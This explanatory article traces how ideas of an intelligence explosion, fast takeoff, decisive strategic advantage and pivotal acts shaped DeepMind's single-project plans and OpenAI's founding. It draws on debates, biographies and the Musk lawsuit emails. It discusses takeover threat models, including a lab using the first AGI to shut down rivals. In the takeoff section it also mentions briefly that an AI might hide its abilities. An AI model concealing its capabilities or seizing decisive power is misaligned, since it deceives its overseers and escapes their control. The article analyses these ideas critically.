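# How belief in a single decisive moment shaped the founding and strategy of AI labs

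## The idea of a decisive moment in AI development

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a decisive moment is a short period in which advanced AI arrives and largely settles the long-run future. Accounts of it usually begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and end with superintelligence, which is far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called the takeoff, which is "fast" or "hard" if it lasts days to months and "slow" or "gradual" if it lasts years.

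Many founders of the leading AI companies held some version of this belief before they started a company. They took it from a small body of writing that includes I. J. Good's work in the 1960s, a 2008 blog debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. These writers disagreed, and a founder who had read them could come away with quite different reasons for building AI, or for fearing that somebody else would.

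### Good's intelligence explosion

Alan Turing outlined the idea in 1951, when he said he expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and at some stage take control (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The mathematician I. J. Good worked out a mechanism for this, first in 1959 and then in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

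Good's argument starts with a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge reproduced the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), along with Good's forecast that somebody would more likely than not build the machine in the twentieth century. Vinge thought Good had not followed the argument to its disturbing conclusion, that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

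Good's argument establishes a loop in which each generation of machines designs a better one, but this loop need not produce an explosion. If each generation took twice as long to design as the one before, machines would keep improving forever, but more and more slowly. The argument also leaves open who builds the first machine and what that builder gains over everyone else.

### Could one small team outrun the world?

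Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute, debated those gaps on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a second, live debate from 2011. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, runaway gain in an AI's abilities.

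Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for a scenario in which a programming team, much like the AI projects of the day, combines a few deep insights of its own with published work and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He reasoned from the history of life. Evolution produced better and better animals, but they almost never improved the process of evolution. Human science similarly accumulates knowledge without changing the brain that produces it. An AI that rewrote its own code would break this pattern because its output would feed back into the process that produced it. Below some threshold of ability, such an AI can do little to improve itself, but above it each gain enables the next, much as a pile of uranium keeps reacting once each fission sets off, on average, at least one more.

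Hanson answered with a thought experiment about a company called UberTool. It plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make still better tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and expand only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built a working hypertext system in the 1960s and first showed the public a computer mouse. Engelbart understood better than almost anyone how computers could help people build better tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a wide community of builders and users.

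Hanson also argued from history that the advantage of moving first had shrunk with each major transition. When humans appeared, they displaced their rivals almost entirely. Farming spread about half through farmers taking territory and half through their neighbors copying and interbreeding with them. Industry gave pioneers such as Edinburgh an even smaller advantage, which did not let them take over the world. Hanson attributed the decline mainly to information leaking more easily, which he considered a good sign.

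Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. He estimated that this would require capability to double about sixty times in roughly a week. Yudkowsky rejected that figure because he allowed for some years of build-up first, and he wrote that a foom lasting two years would support his argument just as well. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of.

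One part of the exchange applies directly to how companies behave. Hanson warned against treating new technologies as wars that somebody must win, because a total war "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Yudkowsky replied by comparing technological development to three kinds of terrain. On smooth ground, nobody takes everything, even if competitors share nothing. On steeper ground, a team can pull away through compound growth if nobody shares, but sharing keeps everybody close. Where there are cliffs, one more discovery gives somebody the option of taking over the world, however much the competitors traded beforehand. He said that belief in a winner can create one only on the steeper ground, where he placed nanotechnology. He placed AI among the cliffs. Hanson wanted an argument for the cliffs that did not depend on people expecting them.

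Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had data that could settle their debate, and AI developed differently than either expected. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be digital copies of human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much further than that approach. Machine learning also came to depend on very large amounts of data and computing power, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's scenario of a small team building such a machine in a basement.

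### Bostrom's formula and the value of a lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument into a more orderly form in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Elon Musk and Sam Altman read before they helped to found OpenAI. His model of takeoff is one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide to the chapter, describes how Bostrom expected the two to change. He expected effort to rise once AI reaches human level, because it would attract more interest and investment, and to rise faster after "crossover", the point at which the system contributes most of the effort to improve itself. Recalcitrance might meanwhile stay low or drop, for instance if researchers find a single missing insight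 or if the project can buy more hardware.

How a system's intelligence grows depends heavily on recalcitrance. If I is intelligence, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance, then dI/dt = O/R. If outsiders supply a constant effort and R stays fixed, I rises in a straight line. After crossover, if the effort is proportional to the system's own intelligence, O = cI. With R still fixed, dI/dt = (c/R)I, which is exponential growth, and every doubling takes the same time. If R falls as the system gets smarter, say R = r/I, then dI/dt = (c/r)I² and each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and the whole endless series would fit inside two years if no physical limit intervened. But if R rises in step with intelligence, R = rI, the two cancel out and growth is a straight line again, even though the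 system is improving itself.

Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one. He defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries, which differs from how later writers used the terms. Grace did not think his argument held, and she most doubted the step that brings a project to crossover. She used Google as an example. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster, and its employees spent about half a percent of their working time searching, the company would make its next improvements only 1.0005 times as fast. An organization has to supply a very large share of its own inputs before its improvements speed up its own progress much.

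The speed of AI progress matters to the idea of a decisive moment because it determines how much of an advantage a lead gives. If two teams follow the same path six months apart and capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader is 2ⁿ times as capable as the follower, where n is the number of doublings in six months.

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in six months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
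| year | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| three months | 2 | 4 times |
| month | 6 | 64 times |
| two weeks | 13 | about 8,000 times |

The same head start that would only be a nuisance to rivals in the top row might end the contest in the bottom row. Bostrom calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world. If the project uses that lead to make itself the single top decision-maker, he calls the resulting world order a singleton. In *Superintelligence 7*, the guide to the next chapter, Katja Grace (2014) writes that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Only the two-week doubling in the table comes near that gain.

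A reader of the guide thought the requirement was too strong, because a project could focus on a well-chosen part of the economy, such as armies, or could steal. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a firm so far ahead would be more likely to have its assets seized than to seize anyone else's. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise.

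### The case for a gradual takeoff

Christiano later set out the main alternative to the sudden picture in a 2018 post, "Takeoff Speeds". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains his case and his later argument with Yudkowsky about it. Christiano's forecast is testable. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and he expects it to double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even this "slow" takeoff would mean growth about six times as fast as today's.

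His main reason is that whatever a developer can build this year, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse version the year before, and a slightly worse version of something transformative is already very valuable. Similarly, AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, and will already have sped up progress.

Yudkowsky's favorite counterexample was the step from chimpanzees to humans, in which a modest change in the brain led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains in those abilities were already possible and a small change could produce them. Companies do select for usefulness, and would make the easy improvements along the way, which weakens the analogy considerably. Yudkowsky had a stronger case for doubting that anyone would see steady progress.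 Regulators can keep weaker systems off the market, and an AI with reasons to hide its abilities may do so, so the economy could look ordinary until very late even if the underlying progress were steady. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Much of the strategic difference between a fast and a gradual takeoff is in who controls the outcome. In a fast takeoff there is little warning, and whoever has the first AI controls the process alone. A gradual takeoff leaves time to test weaker systems and involve governments, but the result depends on competition among many firms and states, with no one in control. A founder who expects a gradual takeoff has far less reason to think that being first will decide the outcome.

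### Four beliefs that travel together

People who talk about a decisive moment usually treat four beliefs as one, though each can be true without the others: that AI progress will jump, that the first to succeed will win everything, that a small group can be first, and that the moment will come soon.

A jump is a break in the curve, and a curve can be steep without one. The AI safety textbook of the French center CeSIA therefore treats the speed of takeoff and its continuity as separate questions. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, describes a forecasting model that replaces the labels "slow" and "fast" with an estimate of how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of jobs to being able to automate all of them. The atomic bomb was a jump produced by a vast state program. The United States then had a monopoly for four years and did not take over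 the world. Readers of Grace's guide disagreed about whether it could have. One thought a few bombs dropped without scruple might have been enough, and another pointed out that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing to the Germans. Grace added that any small group inside the American effort would have found it hard to dominate the world that way. A jump may also be far off. Yudkowsky told his audience in 2011 that his argument required only some progress eventually, not accelerating progress.

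The leader in AI can gain a decisive advantage without a sudden jump in capabilities, if growth is fast and it stays ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo defended this possibility in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). One objection is that the Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few nations, which then kept each other in check. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military advantage in the Gulf War. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones with equipment that was better, but not unfathomably better. However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter the coalition, while several of the states that might fall behind in AI have them.

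Engelbart's small team was years ahead of everyone else but displaced nobody. AGI can also arrive soon through gradual progress. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that gradual takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early than if it comes late, and connects this position with Altman's.

These beliefs also support different strategies. Expecting AGI soon is a reason to start work now, whoever wins. Only someone who thinks a small group can be first has much reason to found a laboratory with a dozen people. Expecting a sudden jump in capability is a reason to solve the safety problems in advance, since there would be no second try. The belief that the first to succeed takes everything makes hurrying look rational, and the results of formal models of AI races depend largely on the size of that prize and how close the competitors are.

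### The pivotal act

If a jump in AI capability gave one project a decisive lead, that project would have to decide how to use it. One option is a pivotal act, which, in the sense most relevant to the labs, is a single action, taken with the first powerful AI, that would prevent others from causing a catastrophe. The usual example appears in *Pivotal Act Intentions*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which describes people who think an AGI team with a safe system should use it to forcibly shut down all other AGI projects, if possible without violence. The essay argued that this plan rested on flawed arguments, would harm any institution that adopted it, and had not won over the successful labs.

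The original definition was broader. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes it as covering "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky meant the term to keep researchers from calling every useful project pivotal. The essay's author began to hear people discuss it only in 2020, ten years after DeepMind's founding and five after OpenAI's. Early founders may well have had the idea, but their letters are unlikely to contain the phrase.

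### Evidence about motive

The best evidence of which of these beliefs moved a given founder is private messages written at the time. Many became public through Musk v. OpenAI, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company he co-founded. An email shows that someone put an idea to a colleague on a certain date, before anyone knew how things would turn out, but it doesn't show whether the writer meant it. Founders wrote to people whose money or labor they wanted, and warning about a dangerous rival is a good way to persuade them. The record is also incomplete, because lawyers chose which messages to file and most conversations were never recorded. A message is stronger evidence when it goes against the writer's interest, or when the writer then made a sacrifice that only the stated belief would explain.

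Sworn testimony comes next. Witnesses risk prosecution for perjury and face cross-examination, so their testimony is good evidence of who attended a meeting, who proposed what, and whether a document is genuine. It is weaker evidence of motive, because a witness is describing a state of mind from years earlier with a verdict at stake. Testimony about a fact is stronger when two opponents agree on it.

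Interviews given later carry no penalty for false statements, and by then the speaker knows which company succeeded. They can include events that no document recorded, and they are reliable evidence of how a founder now wants to explain the past. A founder who says in 2023 that fear of a monopoly drove him in 2015 may be remembering correctly, but there is no way to tell without a document from 2015.

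Publicity, which includes launch announcements, charters, essays by chief executives and material for investors, is the weakest evidence of what a lab believed. A company that expected no decisive moment could still find it useful to announce one. Publicity does show what an organization wanted recruits, customers and regulators to believe, and a charter can also show what the organization promised to do.

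## DeepMind and the plan for a single project

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. They hoped to do it as one careful project with no serious competitor, where the best researchers would work together in one place and nobody would have to hurry. When people apply the word "singleton" to DeepMind, they mean this hope, which is milder than Bostrom's single ruler of the world. For most of the next decade, the founders looked for a way to fund such a project without giving its funders control.

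### Legg, Hassabis and Thiel

At 13, Hassabis was the second-best chess player in the world for his age. He later ran a video game studio, closed it in 2005, and earned a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. Legg also worked there, and Hassabis was drawn to him by a lecture he gave in 2009. Legg had helped popularize the term AGI and had taken superintelligence seriously long before they met. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Millicosm about a recent biography of Hassabis, describes Legg as Hassabis's link to a circle that included Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis since their school days, was never a believer in the way Legg was, according to the same essay, and cared more about practical problems such as hospital care.

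The circle mattered because it had money. Few people were interested in AI in 2010, after half a century of research had produced nothing close to a human brain, as Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) recount in *Ego, fear and money*. One exception was Peter Thiel, an investor who funded a conference called the Singularity Summit. Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak there, according to Hodson's 2019 magazine investigation, *DeepMind and Google*. In his August 2010 talk, "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", he proposed borrowing the brain's general methods of processing information, without writing out the rules of thought by hand or reproducing the brain's wiring. He gave the talk mostly to get a minute with Thiel.

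Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. At a party in Thiel's San Francisco house, Hassabis found a chessboard, which suited him because he knew Thiel loved the game. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told Metz and colleagues. Thiel and his firm supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised.

Thiel, DeepMind's first large backer, believed in AGI and wanted it sooner. At the 2009 summit he had said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to come, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries much more about AI risk, invested later and put in less money. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund skipped the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. An investor with only commercial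 motives would probably have turned the founders down, and to that extent belief in AGI made the company possible.

### One team in a secluded place

Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), gives the fullest account of what he meant to do with the money. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' page on the book, Mallaby talked with Hassabis for over thirty hours and also drew on Suleyman, by then estranged from Hassabis, and on rivals such as OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Mallaby writes that Hassabis never belonged to the Singularity crowd but shared its assumption that a singleton offered the best chance of safe AI. In a passage that the LessWrong essay *Book review* quotes, Mallaby describes Hassabis imagining elite scientists in "a secluded research center", working single-mindedly on safe superintelligence. He traces this vision to the Manhattan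 Project's laboratory in New Mexico and to *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel in which a child prodigy trains on a remote space station and leads other prodigies to save the world.

The plan rested on the belief in a decisive moment. If the first AGI determines what comes after it, the last stretch before AGI is the most dangerous time to have rivals, because each has a reason to skip any test that might let another overtake it. A project without rivals can stop and run the test. On this view, the way to make AI safe is to hire the best people before anyone else does, so that no second project of comparable quality can form. DeepMind's founders thought this project should be theirs because they believed that their understanding of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction in building a technology he considered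 dangerous, since the aim was to reduce its harms and keep its benefits.

The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for a company, though. The United States government began the work because it feared a German bomb, and kept it in one project by paying for all of it and classifying the physics. DeepMind, which started in the attic of a terraced house in Bloomsbury, could keep its scientists only with salaries and interesting problems, and it could not stop anyone else from hiring other scientists.

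Mallaby's biography is the only source for the secluded center. He describes it as something that came up in conversation periodically, which falls short of a plan with a site and a budget. Much of the book also depends on what Hassabis remembered after rivals had caught up with him, when a story about a safer approach that was never tried would have suited him. The evidence is better for the more modest claim that he connected independence with safety. More than two years before the biography came out, Metz and colleagues reported that Hassabis had always told his employees DeepMind would stay independent, and that he believed this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous.

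### The sale to Google

DeepMind stayed independent for a little over three years. The plan to gather the best researchers in one place depended on somebody being able to afford them. In the fall of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students published a neural network that recognized common objects with surprising accuracy, then auctioned themselves to the highest bidder. DeepMind joined the bidding but quickly dropped out. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, about fourteen times what DeepMind had raised at the start, and all three went to Google.

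Thiel stopped investing at about the same time. According to Mallaby, he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, a surprising view in 2012. Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California and hated it. Metz and colleagues write that he decided he had no choice but to sell. Hodson reported that Hassabis didn't need to sell, because the company had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to fund its research by designing games. Both accounts can be true if DeepMind had enough money to keep going but too little to compete for researchers and computing power.

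Elon Musk helped Google find DeepMind. He and Hassabis met around 2012 and had lunch at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if civilization collapsed, and Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it, according to *The control key* (2023), an article in *Time*. A few weeks after the lunch, he described the company to Larry Page, Google's co-founder.

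Facebook offered DeepMind's founders a bigger payout than Google did. The founders insisted that any buyer agree to ban military use of DeepMind's technology and have an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI. Mark Zuckerberg would not agree. Google did, and bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million according to Hodson, or $650 million according to Metz and colleagues. Musk had also bid for DeepMind, saying he wanted to safeguard the technology for humanity, and resented losing.

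The founders' decision to turn down money is the best evidence from DeepMind's early years that they meant what they said about AGI. It is not conclusive, because Hassabis had other reasons to prefer Google. After talking with Zuckerberg, he was convinced that Zuckerberg couldn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, he also chose Google over Musk mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power.

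Hodson reported that the second condition took the form of an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drafted and both sides signed in the year before the sale. The agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, so Google could not take it over unilaterally. Hodson's source was one anonymous person familiar with the transaction, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it. Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board, which would make it much less independent than the condition suggests.

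The agreement also shows how much the founders had planned around a single moment, since its main protection applied to AGI. If capable AI arrived gradually, as a series of useful products with no clear point at which they became AGI, Google could use each one and the board might never have occasion to act.

### The board meets at SpaceX

The Ethics Board first met on August 14, 2015, at SpaceX. DeepMind had invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and both heard its plans. DeepMind had included Musk partly to avoid hard feelings about the sale. Before the end of the year, Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival, and Hoffman later sat on OpenAI's board.

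Hassabis was furious. According to Mallaby, he had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith and they "used what they had heard to double-cross him". This is Hassabis's side of the story, and the timing only partly supports it. Musk had already lost DeepMind to Google, and about a month before the meeting he had fallen out with Page at a birthday party over whether AI would destroy humanity, so he had reasons to start a rival regardless of what he heard at SpaceX. Several sources, including three people who spoke to Metz and colleagues, confirm that the meeting took place, but the claim that it gave Musk and Hoffman something they could use comes from Mallaby.

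DeepMind's criteria for choosing board members favored likely competitors, a problem that better conduct would not have fixed. DeepMind wanted overseers who took AGI seriously, and in 2015 few people with any standing did. Musk qualified because he believed that the first AGI would settle the future, but that belief, combined with his distrust of Google, also gave him a strong reason to want his own project.

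### Project Mario

With the Ethics Board compromised, the founders pursued a plan between 2015 and 2019, code-named Project Mario, under which Google would keep funding DeepMind without having the final say over it. The code name and the terms that follow come from Mallaby's biography.

The plan centered on a nine-person "3-3-3" board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Google and independent outsiders. A majority needs five votes, so neither company could decide anything alone. If the two companies voted as opposing blocs, two of the three outsiders could settle the matter. The board would therefore be as trustworthy as its outsiders in the disputes the founders wanted it for, such as whether to release a dangerous system.

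Hoffman pledged $1 billion to the effort, and a 2018 term sheet, a preliminary outline of a deal, promised $15 billion over ten years. DeepMind lost £282 million (roughly $360 million) in 2017 and spent £200 million on staff alone. Hoffman's pledge would have covered losses at that rate for less than three years, with nothing for growth. The term sheet came to $1.5 billion a year, about four times the 2017 loss. Hoffman's money could strengthen the founders' negotiating position but could not replace Google's funding, so the project still needed Google's consent to become independent of it.

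No final contract followed, and Project Mario collapsed in 2019. Press reports from 2021 independently support the outline of Mallaby's account. According to those reports, the founders had suggested giving DeepMind a nonprofit's legal structure because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI. The reports also date the end somewhat later, with DeepMind telling its staff in the spring of 2021 that Google had rejected its request for more independence and that years of talks were over.

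### Why the plan failed

Google had bought DeepMind and was covering its losses, and it wanted something in return. Page sympathized with Hassabis's ambitions but was less and less involved in running Google. Sundar Pichai, the new chief executive, focused more on the near term, and he and Hassabis were at odds by about 2017. DeepMind's successes made the conflict worse. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, about a decade before most researchers had expected it. Such results made the founders' fears about AGI more believable, but they also made DeepMind more valuable to Google. If Google's leaders believed in a decisive moment, they were unlikely to give up a lab that might decide it, and if they didn't, they would see no reason for the unusual board.

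Google's treatment of DeepMind's medical division suggested that DeepMind would stay separate only as long as that was convenient to Google. Suleyman had set up DeepMind Health in 2016 and promised that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018, the year of the term sheet, Google announced its own health division, and five days later news came that it would absorb DeepMind Health. Hodson found that DeepMind's partner hospitals had three days' notice. DeepMind replied that no contracts had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospitals' consent. DeepMind Health was a side business, however, and at the time Google had hardly interfered with the research on AGI.

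The conflict of interest from the SpaceX meeting also remained. Hoffman, who had offered the most outside money for DeepMind's independence, was on the board of OpenAI, DeepMind's main competitor, around the time of the term sheet.

The parties also never found a trustee whom all sides would accept. DeepMind's founders did not want Google to have final control over AGI, and Google had little reason to leave that control with the three founders, who were its employees. Billionaires who cared about AI had shown that they might start companies of their own. A private singleton had no equivalent of the president to whom the Manhattan Project had answered. The 3-3-3 board did not solve the problem, because it still required choosing three outsiders whom all sides would accept.

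Mallaby concludes that a single project was never realistic. By the end of 2012, at least four companies were prepared to pay millions of dollars for three researchers whose methods were in a published paper. A single project would have required all of those companies not to compete. This argument does not depend on anyone's bad behavior at SpaceX. The LessWrong *Book review* largely accepts that the plan failed because of the egos that AI attracted, but is not convinced that a race was inevitable.

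### Hassabis's verdict on governance

Mallaby reports that Hassabis later decided that governance structures do not secure safety. His opinion has some weight because he had spent years trying to build such structures. But when he gave it, he was running AI research inside a large corporation that had refused him such a structure, and his opinion makes that refusal look less important.

DeepMind's experience is a poor test of whether governance works. The 3-3-3 board never existed, so nobody knows how it would have voted, and the bodies that did exist were weak. Besides the Ethics Board, Suleyman had created an Independent Review Panel to oversee DeepMind Health, but it could not overrule anyone. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window dressing than oversight. When he asked for the powers of a non-executive director, Suleyman scoffed, according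 to people who spoke to Hodson. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended the panel as unusually open because its members owed no duty of confidentiality.

If structures don't secure safety, a founder can still try to take part in the important decisions. Hassabis gained influence inside Google after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and put him in charge of the combined group. By then he was describing the competition as a war, and told Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". He had wanted a single project that could proceed without hurry, but he was now leading one of several competing to move quickly. In June 2026 he spoke of AGI arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and asked for regulation quick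 enough to keep up, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

Millicosm's *Book Review* doubts that the belief ever guided Hassabis's decisions. It argues that if he had thought the Singularity was near, he would have put more into automated coding than into quantum chemistry, and would not have put effort and political capital into replacing hospital pagers. This is a fair objection to the idea that Hassabis expected AGI soon. It bears less on the plan for a single project, since a person can think AGI is decades away and still want one careful team to build it. DeepMind's long and expensive quarrel with Google over control is better evidence of belief in a decisive moment than its choice of research, because the quarrel is hard to explain without that belief.

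Neither of the 2014 conditions seems to have much force now. DeepMind has no independent board over its AGI work. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Google DeepMind makes Gemini, so the agreement is hard to reconcile with a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and in May a group of DeepMind's London staff began trying to unionize.

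Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He told employees that "we have arrived at a pivotal moment in human history" and that he wanted time to "help influence what is to come", in a message Google published as part of Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Peers's *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* argued that the change meant little, because Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, already ran it day to day. But DeepMind engineers who spoke to Nolan saw it as another step in Google's gradual absorption of the lab. Google disputed that power was shifting to its California headquarters and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab without the title of chief executive and reports directly to Pichai.

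## OpenAI as a counterweight to DeepMind

OpenAI's founders, like DeepMind's, thought that AGI was coming, that its arrival could settle a great deal at once, and that it mattered enormously who controlled it. They did not want Google to control it, so in December 2015 they announced a nonprofit lab to compete with Google. Less than two years later, they were accusing one another of seeking the kind of power they had feared DeepMind would gain.

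The record is unusually full because the founders later fought in public, and each side released what helped its case. OpenAI (2024) published many of their messages in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. More came out as exhibits when the case reached trial in 2026, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes them one by one.

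### "Someone other than Google"

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him as writing that, if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would earn what they might at a successful startup. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

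Altman's conclusion depends on the unstated premise that the first lab to reach AGI can use its lead to do something the others cannot undo. In the email, he also treats Google's pace as fixed and does not consider whether a well-funded rival would make Google hurry.

Hassabis had used the same wartime project as a model for his secluded research center, but it fits Altman's purpose better. Like the people who started it, Altman wanted to launch a project because he feared a rival would finish first.

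A month later Altman sent Musk a plan, and Musk replied, "Agree on all." The lab would try to "create the first general AI" and then use it to give individuals more power, which Altman described as the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

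The plan aims both to create the first general AI and to distribute power over AI, and these aims conflict. If power is distributed, many people have capable systems and nobody can dominate the rest, but whoever creates the first general AI has, at least for a while, something that nobody else has. Under Altman's plan, power would be distributed only if the five chose to hand the technology out. Until then they would hold the position that Altman did not want Google to hold, and if they decided by majority, three wealthy men from the technology industry could make that choice.

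Altman and Musk repeatedly discussed how to control the lab. In October, according to The Verge, Altman proposed that he and Musk start a safety board to act as a "second key" before the lab released anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical, because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. In November Altman suggested bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. That month Musk recommended two legal structures, an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it and an entirely independent nonprofit, and the founders chose the nonprofit.

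### Musk's fear of DeepMind

Musk's first idea for OpenAI's name was "Freemind". In November 2015 he explained that it would suggest digital intelligence freely available to all, the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's novels gives its owner power over everyone who wears a lesser one, and it corrupts whoever keeps it. In the same exchange Musk said he would give the lab whatever time was useful, even if that meant less time for SpaceX and Tesla. He wrote that "action should follow belief" if he really believed that AI was potentially the biggest near-term threat to human existence.

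Musk had heard DeepMind's plans at the SpaceX meeting that August, but he described its founders' hope for a single project as a wish to rule the world. Around that time, the founders began trying to limit Google's power over AGI, and their own, through Project Mario, though Musk may not have known this. Even a sympathetic account of their intentions might not have reassured him, because that much power can corrupt well-meaning people too.

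Musk's fear grew in 2016. On February 19 he told Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who ran OpenAI day to day, that DeepMind's chance of creating AGI within two or three years was likely above 10 percent, though perhaps not above 50. Sutskever, who had come to OpenAI from Google, answered that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and he listed several problems that researchers would have to solve first. Such answers were less persuasive to Musk because he believed it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Three days later, in a thread about salaries, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

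These messages went to colleagues who already worked for the lab, so Musk had less reason to exaggerate than he would have with a donor or reporter. But he did want them to work harder, and had asked in the first email for "a high sense of urgency".

Brockman gave the clearest statement of how a second lab was supposed to help in a draft answer for *Wired* that he sent to Musk in March 2016. It said that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. This kind of deterrence depends on a takeoff gradual enough for the agents to stay roughly level. In a fast takeoff, a six-month lead might grow so large that a lab slightly behind could not restrain the leader. The founders therefore had two reasons to keep up with DeepMind, since they could hope to restrain it if progress was gradual or to beat it if progress was sudden.

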